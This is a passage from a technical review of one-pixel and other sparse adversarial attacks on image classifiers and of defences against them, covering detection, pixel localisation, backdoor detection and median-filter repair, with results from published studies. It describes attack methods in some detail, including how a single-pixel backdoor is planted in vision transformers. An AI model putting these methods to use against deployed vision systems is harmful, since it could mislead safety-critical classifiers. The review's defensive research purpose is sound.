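# Defending image classifiers against one-pixel and other sparse attacks: detection, adversarial training and certification

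## How sparse attacks work and where a defence can act

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "dog". It is now almost always a neural network. Classifiers do well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can make them err by altering a picture slightly. Most attacks that researchers study change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Sparse attacks instead change very few pixels, sometimes only one, and can turn each of them any colour. The result can be a visible speck, but a person still recognises the picture. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) mentions broken pixels in LED screens and stickers on road signs as physical counterparts.

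This research often uses two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs, which researchers usually resize to 224 by 224 pixels. One pixel is therefore about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.002% of a resized ImageNet image.

### What the attacker may change

Write an image as x, with every colour value scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and write the attacker's change as δ. A sparse attack with pixel budget k obeys two conditions:

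- at most k pixels of x + δ differ from those of x;
- every value of x + δ still lies between 0 and 1.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives the altered image x + δ any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier gives the class the attacker wanted. Papers often write the limit on changed entries as ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k, where the "l0 norm" counts the nonzero entries of δ. Some write the budget k as ε, t or d.

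An RGB pixel has three colour channels. Zhong and Liu count a pixel as changed if any of its channels changes, while other papers count the changed channels. A limit of 50 pixels lets the attacker set 150 channel values, but a limit of 50 channel values lets the attacker fully recolour only 16 pixels. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) warn in *Sparse-RS* that the two rules are not directly comparable. They attacked a CIFAR-10 model whose training had made it more resistant to a related kind of attack. Its error rate rose to 81.0% with a limit of 24 pixels and to 38.3% with a limit of 24 channel values. "Budget" here always means a limit on pixels.

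### Why the shape of the allowed set matters

The set of images that a sparse attacker may produce is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two images in the set can pass outside it. For example, an attacker who may change one pixel of a black image can turn either the top left or the bottom right pixel white, but the image halfway between these two results has two grey pixels and breaks the one-pixel limit. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, describe the set as a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of pixels. If the attacker may change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, there are more than 10⁴¹ such pieces.

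Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard tool for attacks that touch every pixel, works less well when the attacker may change only k pixels. PGD takes a small step along the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest, then moves the result back to the nearest allowed image. With a limit of k pixels, moving back means discarding all but k of the changes. Small steps tend to leave the same k pixels in place, so the search gets stuck.

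A second difficulty is that a gradient describes small changes, while a sparse attack moves a pixel across its whole range. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) bounds the resulting error in the gradient's prediction for one pixel at λC/2, where C is the number of channels and λ measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. In practice, the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel were only weakly correlated (0.10 to 0.28) on nine CIFAR-10 models from the public RobustBench collection.

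The same shape also makes it harder to prove that a classifier is robust. Verification tools that scale to large networks usually compute bounds over a convex set, so the sparse set must first be enclosed in one. The simplest choice is a box, but if the attacker may pick any pixel, the box contains every possible image, and no useful classifier gives all images the same answer. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen showed that the smallest convex set containing the sparse set is exactly the overlap of the box with a stretched version of the "l1 ball", a set that limits the total amount of change instead of the number of changed pixels. A linear function has the same minimum and maximum over this overlap as over the sparse set, and both can be found by adding up the k most extreme single-pixel contributions. This makes verification manageable, although it still takes a lot of computation.

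### The one-pixel attack

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) studies the extreme case, in which the attacker can change only one pixel. It represents each candidate attack as five numbers: the pixel's row and column, and its new red, green and blue values. A CIFAR-10 image with 256 levels per channel has about 17 billion candidates, too many to test exhaustively for every image.

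Their search method is differential evolution, which Storn and Price (1997), in *Differential Evolution*, had devised for functions without usable gradients. It keeps a population of candidates and improves them in rounds:

1. Draw 400 candidates at random, with positions spread evenly over the image and colours centred on mid-grey.
2. For each candidate, pick three members of the population at random and combine them into a "child": child = x₁ + F · (x₂ − x₃), with F = 0.5.
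3. Put the child's pixel into the image, run the classifier, and compare the child with its parent. The better of the two survives.
4. Repeat for up to 100 rounds, or stop early once the classifier's probabilities have shifted far enough.

Suppose x₁ is (10, 12, 200, 30, 40), x₂ is (14, 8, 250, 90, 60) and x₃ is (12, 10, 150, 110, 20). Half the difference between x₂ and x₃ is (1, −1, 50, −10, 20), so the child is (11, 11, 250, 20, 60), a neighbouring position with a stronger red. As the population gathers around a good solution, the differences shrink, so the search takes finer steps without any adjustment by the user. Su and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign inside the bracket, almost certainly by mistake. With F = 0.5, the plus sign would roughly double the coordinates and put many children outside the image. Su and colleagues also left out the original method's crossover step,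 which mixes some of the parent's numbers into the child.

"Better" in step 3 refers only to the classifier's output probabilities. A targeted attack raises the probability of the wanted class, and the untargeted attack on ImageNet lowers that of the true class. The attacker needs neither the network's weights nor its gradients. Researchers call this black-box access, whereas an attacker with white-box access can read the weights and compute gradients. Croce and colleagues also describe a stricter black-box case, in which the attacker sees only the winning label. The search as described would then have no probabilities to compare.

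The attack is slow but feasible. It took 12,400 to 20,000 classifier runs per image on the CIFAR-10 networks, on average, and 25,600 on ImageNet. The change to the pixel itself is large, with each colour channel moving by an average of 123 to 158 steps out of 255, so a defence that inspects the input has something to look for.

The success rates of the untargeted one-pixel attack vary widely:

| Test images | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 | AlexNet |
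|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% | – |
| CIFAR-10, original version | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% | – |
| ImageNet | – | – | – | 16.04% |

The first row averages 68.4% and the second 29.7%, so both "about 70%" and "about 30%" are quoted for CIFAR-10. The two rows use different test images. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, distributes its own CIFAR-10 test set of 300,000 images. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Image Classification (CIFAR-10) on Kaggle*, only 10,000 of them count towards a competitor's score, and the rest are there to make it difficult to cheat by labelling images by hand. Su and colleagues noticed that some of the images were rotated, clipped or blurred, and that some had random bad pixels. Networks classify such images with less confidence, so a smaller perturbation is enough to change the predicted class.

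The counting also differs between the two experiments. In the Kaggle experiment, the researchers attacked all images, including those the network had already misclassified, and treated the network's prediction as the true label. On the original data, they attacked only images the network classified correctly. They did not measure how much of the gap comes from each cause. They also altered two of the networks slightly between the experiments.

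The lower row is the relevant one for judging a defence, since an attacker can spoil only an answer that was already right. A later experiment in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019) followed the same rule on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attack succeeded on 33% of them against a ResNet, a deep network with shortcut connections between layers, and on 59% against LeNet, a much older and smaller design.

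The ImageNet figure is weaker evidence. It comes from 150 images and one network with a clean accuracy of 57%. Su and colleagues also searched no harder than on CIFAR-10, although the images had about 50 times as many pixels, so more searching might well have raised the figure.

Vulnerable pixels are not rare, at least in the Kaggle images. A random search succeeded on 49.70% of these images against the all-convolutional network, but on only 15.57% against VGG16. The evolutionary search reached a success rate of about 86% when it changed three or five pixels instead of one.

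It is unclear how far these findings apply to current models. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies and found that most of the evidence came from convolutional networks such as LeNet, VGG and ResNet. There were almost no measurements on vision transformers, the design behind many newer image models, and they caution against treating this gap as evidence that transformers are either robust or vulnerable. They also advise against ranking attacks by published success rates, because the studies used different data, networks and goals.

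### How one pixel reaches the output

A convolutional network passes small filters over the image, layer after layer. Each filter response in the first layer depends on a small patch of the image, and responses in deeper layers depend on larger patches, so a single pixel can influence much of the last layer. Vargas and Su introduced propagation maps to show this influence. They run the original and the attacked image through the network, subtract the two sets of filter responses at each layer, and keep the largest absolute difference across the filters at each position. In the 2020 workshop version of their paper, the formula for layer i is PMᵢ = maxₖ |FMᵢ,ₖ − FMᵢ,ₖᵃᵈᵛ|, where FMᵢ,ₖ is the response map of filter k (here an index, not the pixel budget) and "adv" marks the attacked image.

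In a successful attack on a ResNet, the difference began as a small spot and ended up strongly affecting more than a quarter of the last layer's map. But failed attacks sometimes spread just as far. In one, the network's confidence in the right class fell from 99% to 52%, while in another with a similar map it fell only from 100% to 99%. Vargas and Su also averaged the differences over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks and could not tell the two groups apart, so a large internal disturbance is a poor sign that the network's answer has changed.

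The success of a one-pixel attack depends heavily on the pixel's position. Vargas and Su took the colour change from each successful attack and applied it to another pixel of the same image. The attack still worked in 4.9% of cases on LeNet and 3.1% on ResNet when they chose a random pixel, compared with 33.1% and 31.3% when they chose one of the eight adjacent pixels. Neighbouring pixels feed largely the same filters, so the weak spot is better thought of as a small region than as a single pixel.

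### Attacks with larger budgets

Attackers who can change more pixels have better options than differential evolution. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses gradients to estimate which pixels matter most and changes those first. Carlini and Wagner's attack starts with a change spread over the whole image and reduces it to fewer pixels. SparseFool treats the boundary between two classes as locally flat and searches for a short path across it. PGD₀ is projected gradient descent with a projection that limits the change to k pixels, and σ-zero minimises a smooth substitute for the pixel count. CornerSearch needs no gradients, but its first phase alone takes eight queries per pixel, or about 400,000 for an ImageNet image.

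The current standard attacks for evaluation are Sparse-RS, a black-box random search; Sparse-PGD, a white-box attack fast enough to use during training; and Sparse-AutoAttack, which combines the two. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces Gradient-guided Random Search, which uses the gradient to propose pixels but keeps a change only if the classifier's true loss improves. It beat Sparse-AutoAttack or came within one percentage point of it in 17 of 18 main test settings.

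A defence's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. On the RobustBench CIFAR-10 models, PGD₀ and σ-zero left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images correctly classified as Sparse-AutoAttack did. A defence tested only against the weaker attacks may therefore look more robust than it is.

### Where a defence can act

A defence can act earliest on the input, before anyone relies on the classifier's answer. A defender can search for the victim pixel (the one the attacker altered), replace suspicious pixels with plausible colours, or flag the whole image and refuse to classify it. These methods leave the trained network unchanged, so an operator can add them to a system already in use, but they add processing time to every image. Su and colleagues raise this objection to detectors that process an image and then classify it again, because security cameras and self-driving cars must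 handle many frames per second.

A defender can also change the trained weights. In adversarial training, the trainer generates new attacked images throughout training, and the model learns to classify them correctly with the altered pixel still in place. This adds considerable computation to training, but not to using the model. Every batch of training images requires a new round of attacks, so the speed of an attack matters to defenders as well.

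The remaining option is to prove that, for a given image, no change within the budget alters the finished model's prediction. Unlike a test, such a proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But a method may fail to prove that a stable prediction is stable.

### How to measure a defence

Each kind of defence has its own measures, and papers name them inconsistently. The following definitions apply throughout.

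| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Localisation rate | Share of attacked images in which the method names the victim pixel |
| Detection rate | Share of attacked images that the detector flags |
| False alarm rate | Share of clean images that the detector flags |
| Clean accuracy | Share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly |
| Robust accuracy | Share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and pixel budget |
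| Certified radius | Number of changed pixels up to which a proof guarantees an unchanged prediction |

A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a detector that flags every image catches every attack. *USAD* (2026) introduces a statistical detector and reports both its power (the detection rate) and its type-I error (the false alarm rate). With type-I error under control, power was 1.000 in nearly all tests, including those on Sparse-PGD images with 10 to 100 changed pixels. That range excludes one-pixel attacks, so the result does not show how well the detector catches them.

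Even a low false alarm rate can be a burden when attacks are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but also flags 1% of clean images. Among 100,000 images, it will flag 95 attacks and 999 clean images, so more than 90% of its alarms will be false.

Robust accuracy counts the whole test set, while an attack's success rate usually counts only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. An attack with a 30% success rate therefore reduces a model with 90% clean accuracy to a robust accuracy of 63%, not 70%. Some papers, including one by Croce and colleagues, report the complement, here 37%, as robust error.

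A certified radius applies to one prediction on one image. If the radius is three, changing up to three pixels to any colours cannot alter that prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, so the measure for a whole model is the share of test images it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least k. This share is a lower bound on the model's true accuracy when an attacker can change up to k pixels, while accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might fool the model on more images.

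## Locating the altered pixel: trigger detection and candidate detection

A defender who knows which pixel the attacker altered can replace it and classify the image again. *Detection Mechanisms of One-Pixel Attack* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) proposes two ways to find that pixel. Trigger detection requires the network's weights and gradients and returns a single pixel, while candidate detection requires only the output probabilities and returns a short list of possible pixels. Both methods do far better than random guessing but miss the altered pixel in most images.

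### Trigger detection

Trigger detection comes from research on backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in a network, typically by adding a small pattern to some of the training images and giving them all the same wrong label. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns that label to almost any image with the pattern, which is called a trigger.

In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, showed how to find a backdoor without knowing what its trigger looks like. They reasoned that a backdoor works as a shortcut, so pushing every image into the attacker's class should take a much smaller change than pushing every image into any other class. To measure the change, they blend a pattern Δ into a clean image x through a mask m:

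x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The mask holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 0 the pixel keeps its colour, and at 1 it takes the colour of the pattern. The search then runs as follows:

1. Choose a class y. Use gradient descent to find the mask and pattern that minimise Loss(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m| over a set of clean images, where f is the network. The first term is large when the network does not assign the altered images to y. The second term adds up the mask values (the mask's "L1 norm"), which keeps the mask small. The weight λ varies during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up in class y.
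2. Repeat this for every class, which gives one mask size per class.
3. Look for a class whose mask is unusually small.

In step 3, Wang, Yao and colleagues compare the size of each mask with the median. Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 40, 48, 55, 60, 64, 70, 75, 83 and 90. The median is 62, and the median distance from it is 13.5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826, a standard correction for normally distributed data, gives a unit of about 20. The smallest mask is 50 below the median, or 2.5 units, and the next smallest is 1.1 units below. The cut-off is 2, so only the class with the smallest mask counts as backdoored. In their experiments, all six backdoored networks scored above 3 and their clean counterparts scored below 2.

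Wang, Cai and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to one-pixel attacks. They define the trigger as the single pixel with the greatest influence on the classification. They treat each class in turn as the attacker's possible target, solve for the trigger, and look for a trigger whose norm is unusually small compared with the others. That trigger's class is the suspected target, and the trigger itself is the suspected victim pixel. Their formula omits the weight λ and writes m as a single number.

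In one example of an attacked image, the 751st of the 1,024 pixels had a norm for the class "airplane" that was clearly different from all the others, and this was the victim pixel. Its norm was lower for "airplane" than for the other nine classes, so the method also identified the attacker's target class.

Anyone reproducing the method will have to fill some gaps. The formula contains only clean images and a target class, so taken literally, it would give the same pixel for every suspect image with that target. However, the illustration shows a separate norm for each pixel of one attacked image, so the experiment must have included an image-specific step that the formula omits. The plot's scale also runs to 350, although m cannot exceed 1 for a single pixel.

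### Candidate detection

The attacker's search does not have to find the most influential pixel, only one that works. Wang, Cai and colleagues recognised that trigger detection will miss the victim pixel whenever the two differ, and they designed candidate detection to return several pixels instead of one. It runs the attacker's own search method, differential evolution, on the suspect image, with the same population size and scale factor as the original attack. The scoring and selection are different:

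1. Choose a class and measure how much each candidate pixel changes the classifier's confidence in it.
2. Generate 400 new candidates, measure these too, and keep the 400 that change the confidence most.
3. Stop when the best C candidates all exceed a threshold of 90%, or after 100 rounds.
4. Repeat for the remaining classes. Return C candidates, or report failure if no class reached the threshold.

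Such a search should find the victim pixel, because restoring its original colour also restores the image's original class. However, changing other pixels may also change the class, and no step in the procedure distinguishes them from the victim pixel.

The text applies the 90% threshold to the probability of the class, while the pseudocode applies it to the change in that probability. The difference matters because an attacked image may already have a high probability for the attacker's class, which leaves little room for it to rise. The pseudocode also does not specify which candidates to return when several classes reach the threshold.

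The search can take 400,000 classifier runs for one small image, given ten classes, 100 rounds and 400 new candidates per round. Su and colleagues needed 20,000 runs on average to attack a VGG16 network, so the defender may have to run the classifier 20 times as often as the attacker.

### What the experiment measured

To test both methods, Wang, Cai and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 to an accuracy of 93.4% and attacked 60,000 images, always targeting the class "airplane". CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, 50,000 of them meant for training, so the network had probably been trained on most of the attacked images. The attack made the network classify 8,655 images of other things as airplanes, and 8,000 of these served as the test set.

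| Method | Pixels named | Localisation rate | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger detection | 1 | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Candidate detection | 1 | 5.4% | 0.1% |
| Candidate detection, average of five runs | 5 | 24.7% | 0.5% |
| Candidate detection, best of five runs | 5 | 30.1% | 0.5% |
| Candidate detection | 10 | about 30% | 1.0% |

A random guess finds the victim pixel in one of 1,024 cases, so trigger detection did about 93 times better than chance. With five candidates, the average run did about 50 times better than chance. Both results are still too weak to build a defence on. A defender who repaired all five candidates would miss the victim pixel in three out of four attacked images.

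The study's headline figure of 30.1% for candidate detection is the best of five runs, which scored 20.4%, 24.3%, 30.1%, 21.9% and 26.7%. The 9.1% for trigger detection is an average, so it should be compared with the mean of those runs, 24.7%. Even that comparison favours candidate detection because it has five guesses, and trigger detection did better when each method had only one.

The five runs also differ more than expected, with almost ten percentage points between the best and worst. If each run covered all 8,000 images, chance should move the result by only about half a point. A spread this large would be expected from runs on roughly 100 images each. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so even the average should be read with some caution.

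The order of the candidates seems to carry little information. If all five were as likely to be right as the first, their combined rate would be five times 5.4%, or 27%, close to the observed average.

The "detection success rate" that Wang, Cai and colleagues report is a localisation rate in the sense used here, because every test image had been attacked and the methods only had to find where the change was. The study therefore gives no false alarm rate, and the researchers leave distinguishing attacked images from clean ones to future work.

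That task is hard because a search for influential pixels often succeeds on clean images too. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, found that 60.2% of the clean images they tested on a VGG16 network had at least one pixel that could change the answer. A defender who flagged every image with such a pixel would reject more than half of these clean images. The 90% threshold in candidate detection would lower this share, but only a test on clean images could show by how much.

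Later citations add to the confusion. Morshed and colleagues list the 30.1% in a column of attack success rates. Beside it, they write that detection fails without access to the model's internals, but the 30.1% comes from the method that doesn't need that access.

### Why the backdoor analogy is weak

Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern that changes the classification of nearly every image, as a backdoor trigger does. A one-pixel attacker does not modify the network and tailors the change to a single image. Wang, Yao and colleagues themselves describe an adversarial change as specific to its image and ineffective on others. Wang, Cai and colleagues nevertheless assume that the right change to the trigger pixel can move every image of the original class into the target class. Any single pixel is unlikely to have this effect on a normally trained network. If the trigger pixel is the same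 for all images, the 9.1% mostly measures how often attacks happen to change that pixel.

A second weakness is that, even if the analogy held, an optimiser that looks for the smallest effective change may not return the change the attacker made. In four of the six backdoored networks, Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern in the same place as the original trigger. In the other two, the recovered pattern was elsewhere in the image and much smaller. One had a mask size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the attacker's trigger. These patterns still served the original purpose of showing whether the network had a backdoor and which class it targeted, but localisation requires the correct position.

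#### One-pixel signatures

One-pixel signatures also belong to backdoor research, despite a name that suggests one-pixel attacks. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Signature*, start from a default image, which can be plain black or the average of all training images. They change one pixel at a time, try every brightness value, and record the highest probability that each class can reach:

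S_k(i, j) = max over v of p(class k | default image with pixel (i, j) set to v)

This gives one map per class, and together the maps form the model's signature. A 32 by 32 image with 256 brightness values takes about 262,000 classifier runs. Changing all three channels together keeps the number the same for colour images. The defender does this computation once per model, while candidate detection can take more computation than that for each image.

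Huang and colleagues then trained a second classifier to tell the signatures of clean models from those of backdoored ones. They used 300 models of each kind for training and tested the classifier on 600 others, whose triggers were not in the training set. Its accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods, including Neural Cleanse. The difference between signatures was easy to see in ImageNet models, where the highest value in the average signature was 0.07 for clean models and 0.90 for backdoored ones.

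A signature helps a buyer decide whether to trust a model from an outside supplier. It cannot show which pixel of a given photograph an attacker changed, because its calculation does not use the photograph.

#### Single-pixel backdoors

Attackers can also use a single pixel as a backdoor trigger. In *One Pixel is All I Need*, Deng and Zhou (2024) did this with vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them together. In some of the training images, they added a pixel that was black if its patch was bright and white if its patch was dark, then trained the model for one more round. The pixel had no fixed position, so the model learned to respond to a pixel that contrasts with its surroundings.

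The backdoored model then assigned the attacker's class to 98.69% of ImageNet validation images when one pixel changed, and its accuracy on clean images did not fall. The rate reached 100% when the attacker could try different positions and colours for each image. The ordinary one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues reached only 16% on ImageNet, even though any wrong class counted as a success.

Deng and Zhou used a sensitivity map to choose where to put the pixel. They computed the gradient at every pixel for 1,000 images and added up the results, so that the content of individual images largely cancelled out. The centres of the patches were more sensitive than the edges. Trigger detection is based on the idea of a pixel that matters whatever the image shows, and the sensitivity map comes closer to that idea than anything in an ordinary one-pixel attack.

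Deng and Zhou report that Neural Cleanse could neither reconstruct the trigger nor detect the backdoor, even though the trigger was a single pixel. This is probably because Neural Cleanse searches for one fixed mask and pattern, while the trigger's position and colour vary from image to image. They ran this test on smaller tasks because ImageNet has too many classes for a search that treats each class separately.

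If single-pixel changes alter a model's answer on nearly every image, the defender should suspect the model and replace or retrain it. Searching individual images for altered pixels makes sense only when the model itself is sound.

### Mapping every vulnerable pixel

How well any localisation method can do depends on how many pixels the attacker could have used. Zhao and colleagues measured this with VrdAttack, short for Vulnerable Region Discovery Attack. Ordinary differential evolution is a poor tool for the purpose, because its candidates gradually gather around the best solution and end up nearly identical. VrdAttack keeps them apart by dividing each candidate's score by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

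F′ᵢ = Fᵢ / Σⱼ sh(dᵢⱼ), where sh(d) = 1 − d/γ if d < γ, and 0 otherwise

F is the ordinary score, such as the drop in confidence in the true class, and d is the distance between two candidates. The radius γ was 4 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 6 for ImageNet. Each candidate also counts as its own neighbor, at distance 0, so an isolated candidate keeps its full score.

Two candidates one pixel apart might score 0.90 and 0.88, while a third, far away, scores 0.60. For each of the first two, the sum is 1 + 0.75, and dividing by it lowers their scores to 0.51 and 0.50. The third keeps its 0.60 and now ranks first, so the search continues to explore a part of the image that an ordinary search would soon abandon.

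Zhao and colleagues compared VrdAttack with ten separate runs of the ordinary one-pixel attack. The table shows how many different pixels each approach found in the CIFAR-10 images it attacked successfully.

| Network | VrdAttack, any wrong class | Ten ordinary runs, any wrong class | VrdAttack, fixed target class | Ten ordinary runs, fixed target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 37.3 | 1.3 | 29.4 | 1.2 |
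| Network in Network | 40.8 | 1.9 | 27.9 | 1.6 |
| VGG16 | 41.7 | 2.7 | 20.6 | 3.2 |

On VGG16, VrdAttack took about 4 seconds per image, and the ten ordinary runs took 37 seconds. Its counts are still minimums, since this kind of search can miss pixels where an attack would succeed.

The VGG16 results help explain the experiment of Wang, Cai and colleagues. If the attacker chose at random among 20.6 workable pixels, one guess from that set would be right in about 5% of cases, and five different guesses would include the right pixel in about 24%. The measured rates were 5.4% and 24.7%. The close match may be partly luck, because the two teams trained their networks separately and Zhao and colleagues counted workable pixels in clean rather than attacked images. But we would expect such a match if candidate detection finds workable pixels and cannot tell which one the attacker used.

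By the same reasoning, ten different guesses should succeed in almost half of all cases, yet moving from five candidates to ten brought no gain. Wang, Cai and colleagues attribute this to diminishing returns. A more specific possible explanation is the crowding that VrdAttack corrects, since the extra candidates may mostly have been the same few pixels in slightly different colours. Their procedure does not require the C candidates to lie at different positions, and adding that rule would be an easy improvement.

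The low counts for the ordinary attack suggest that an attacker who uses the standard search is fairly predictable, because ten runs on the same image may keep returning to the same two or three pixels. Defenders cannot easily exploit this, because predicting the attacker's choice requires the clean image and they have only the altered one. An attacker can also avoid being predictable, with almost no extra effort, by running VrdAttack and picking one of the results at random.

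Zhao and colleagues also found that 29% to 40% of the vulnerable pixels lay in the background, so a defender cannot search only the main object. Any two of the three networks shared only 5% to 8% of their vulnerable pixels, which means a defender cannot rely on one network to find those of another. Because the pixels that caused ships to be classified as planes were mainly in the background, the results of Wang, Cai and colleagues, whose only target was "airplane", may not carry over to other classes.

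The problem persists in larger images. On ImageNet, VrdAttack succeeded on 11.7% of images with AlexNet and 10.7% with ResNet50, and it found an average of 28.5 and 21.6 vulnerable pixels in them, respectively. These numbers are similar to those for CIFAR-10, but the vulnerable pixels are scattered among about 50,000 pixels.

Training the network to resist small changes spread over the whole image reduces the number of vulnerable images more than the number of pixels in each where a one-pixel attack can succeed. On ResNet18, two such training methods lowered the share of vulnerable CIFAR-10 images from 28.4% to 14.0% and 9.7%. The images that remained vulnerable still had an average of 29.0 and 17.8 such pixels, respectively.

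### Choosing and testing a localisation method

For small images, sweeping over all pixels is a sensible alternative to candidate detection. As a baseline, Zhao and colleagues visited each pixel in turn and ran a short search for a colour that would change the classification. This took 40,960 classifier runs per CIFAR-10 image, about a tenth of the maximum for candidate detection. On VGG16, the sweep found at least one pixel that could change the classification in 60.0% of images, almost the same share as VrdAttack, and an average of 30.6 such pixels per vulnerable image. A sweep always visits the victim pixel, although it may not try the right colour there. On ImageNet it would need more than two million runs per image, which is too many for most uses.

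Neither the sweep nor VrdAttack is a complete localisation method. Zhao and colleagues designed VrdAttack to reveal a model's weak spots and tested it on clean images. On an attacked image, it would list pixels that can change the model's current answer, and the defender would still need to rank them. None of these searches uses pixel colour, which is an obvious clue. The altered pixel often stands out from its neighbours, while most other pixels on the list still have their natural colours.

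A test of such a method should also give credit for near misses. Vargas and Su showed that adjacent pixels often share a weakness. A search may therefore pick out a neighbour of the victim pixel, which Wang, Cai and colleagues would count as a failure. If the defender then repairs a 3 by 3 block around each suspected pixel, a miss by one pixel does no harm. Reporting how often a guess falls within one pixel of the victim pixel would show how much this matters. Random guessing would come that close in at most 0.9% of cases on a CIFAR-10 image.

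## Repairing the image before it is classified

A defender who cannot locate the altered pixel can repair the whole image and classify the result. The repair runs on every image, so the defender does not have to decide whether an attack took place, but clean images may lose details that the classifier needs.

### The median filter

The simplest repair is the median filter. A small window, usually 3 by 3 pixels, moves across the image, and at each position the filter replaces the middle pixel with the median of the nine values in the window. It treats each colour channel separately. In the following window, an attacker has changed the middle value from 54 to 255:

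```
52   55   54
57  255   53
56   58   51
```

The sorted values are 51, 52, 53, 54, 55, 56, 57, 58 and 255. The filter outputs the fifth value, the median, which is 55 here and would have been 54 on the clean image. The output is either 54 or 55 whatever value the attacker chooses for the middle pixel. An averaging filter protects much less, because its output would rise from 54 to 77 and the altered pixel would raise the average in all nine windows that contain it.

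An attacker who can change several pixels can defeat the median filter by choosing pixels that are close together. If the attacker also sets the top row to 255, four of the nine values are 255 and the median is 58, the largest unaltered value. If the attacker changes the 57 to 255 as well, five of the nine values are 255, and so is the median. Five altered pixels can set at most two pixels of the filtered image this way, and they set two only if they form a 2 by 3 block with one pixel missing.

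Fewer pixels are enough in some places. Where a dark area meets a bright one, a window may hold four values near 50 and four near 200. The ninth value decides the median, so a single altered pixel can move the output by about 150. At the corners of the image, the window extends past the border, and many programs fill the gap by mirroring the edge pixels. The corner pixel then appears four times in its window and each of its direct neighbours twice, so two altered pixels can set the median.

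### Tests of the median filter

Arvidsson, Al-Mashahedi and Boldt (2023), in *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with the three network designs that Su and colleagues had attacked. They trained each design three times, once on the original images alone, once with rotated, shifted, sheared, zoomed or mirrored copies added, and once with copies containing random noise added. They then ran an untargeted one-pixel attack on 1,000 test images for each of the nine networks. They tried two repairs separately, a 3 by 3 median filter and random noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the colour range. They ran the attack against the network without the repair, which simulates an attacker who does not know about the defence.

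| Network and extra training images | Correct before attack | Correct after attack | Correct after attack and filter | Successful attacks that the filter undid | Successful attacks that noise undid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional, none | 80.1% | 44.3% | 64.6% | 56.7% | 44.7% |
| All-convolutional, rotated etc. | 84.1% | 53.7% | 75.8% | 72.7% | 28.0% |
| All-convolutional, noisy | 49.8% | 27.9% | 40.2% | 56.2% | 34.7% |
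| Network in Network, none | 85.4% | 47.2% | 71.4% | 63.4% | 34.8% |
| Network in Network, rotated etc. | 83.0% | 48.4% | 73.9% | 73.7% | 19.1% |
| Network in Network, noisy | 85.0% | 58.0% | 74.1% | 59.6% | 20.4% |
| VGG16, none | 81.5% | 28.8% | 65.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% |
| VGG16, rotated etc. | 82.5% | 34.1% | 69.4% | 72.9% | 24.0% |
| VGG16, noisy | 84.1% | 39.5% | 67.4% | 62.6% | 27.1% |

The filter undid 2,201 of 3,336 successful attacks, or 66%, which is better than the "half" given in the study's abstract. Noise undid only 30%, and Arvidsson and colleagues point out that it does not remove the altered pixel. The test was fairly hard, since the attack succeeded on 51% of the correctly classified images for the three networks trained without extra images, compared with about 30% when Su and colleagues attacked the same version of CIFAR-10.

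The accuracy figures after filtering are upper limits. Arvidsson and colleagues noticed that a repair sometimes caused the classifier to mislabel an image that had withstood the attack, but they did not count these cases. They also did not measure how the repairs affected clean images.

Even a small loss of accuracy on clean images can outweigh the filter's gains when attacks are rare. If the filter turned 1% of the correct answers from the first network in the table into errors, it would lose 8 correct answers among 1,000 clean images. Among 1,000 attacked images, it would recover 203 correct answers and lose about 4. The filter would then improve overall accuracy only if more than about 4% of all images were under attack. If it turned 10% of the correct answers into errors, that share would rise to about a third. A defender who considers a successful attack worse than an ordinary error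 could accept the filter even when a smaller share of images is attacked.

The filter always erased the visible trace of the altered pixel, so the remaining failures had another cause. Arvidsson and colleagues attributed them to the blur, which made some images hard for the networks to classify, especially when a network's confidence had been low from the start. A line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a window, so the filter removes it, and in a 32 by 32 image such a line may be a mast or a leg. The researchers suggest also training the networks on smoothed images so that they learn to classify them.

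*REVIVE* (2026) shows the same problem in a more practical setting, simulated vandalism of the camera view in self-driving cars. Median filtering made isolated artefacts less visible but did not reliably restore the results of a YOLOv8 object detector, perhaps because it also blurred the features the detector relies on.

### Replacing only suspicious pixels

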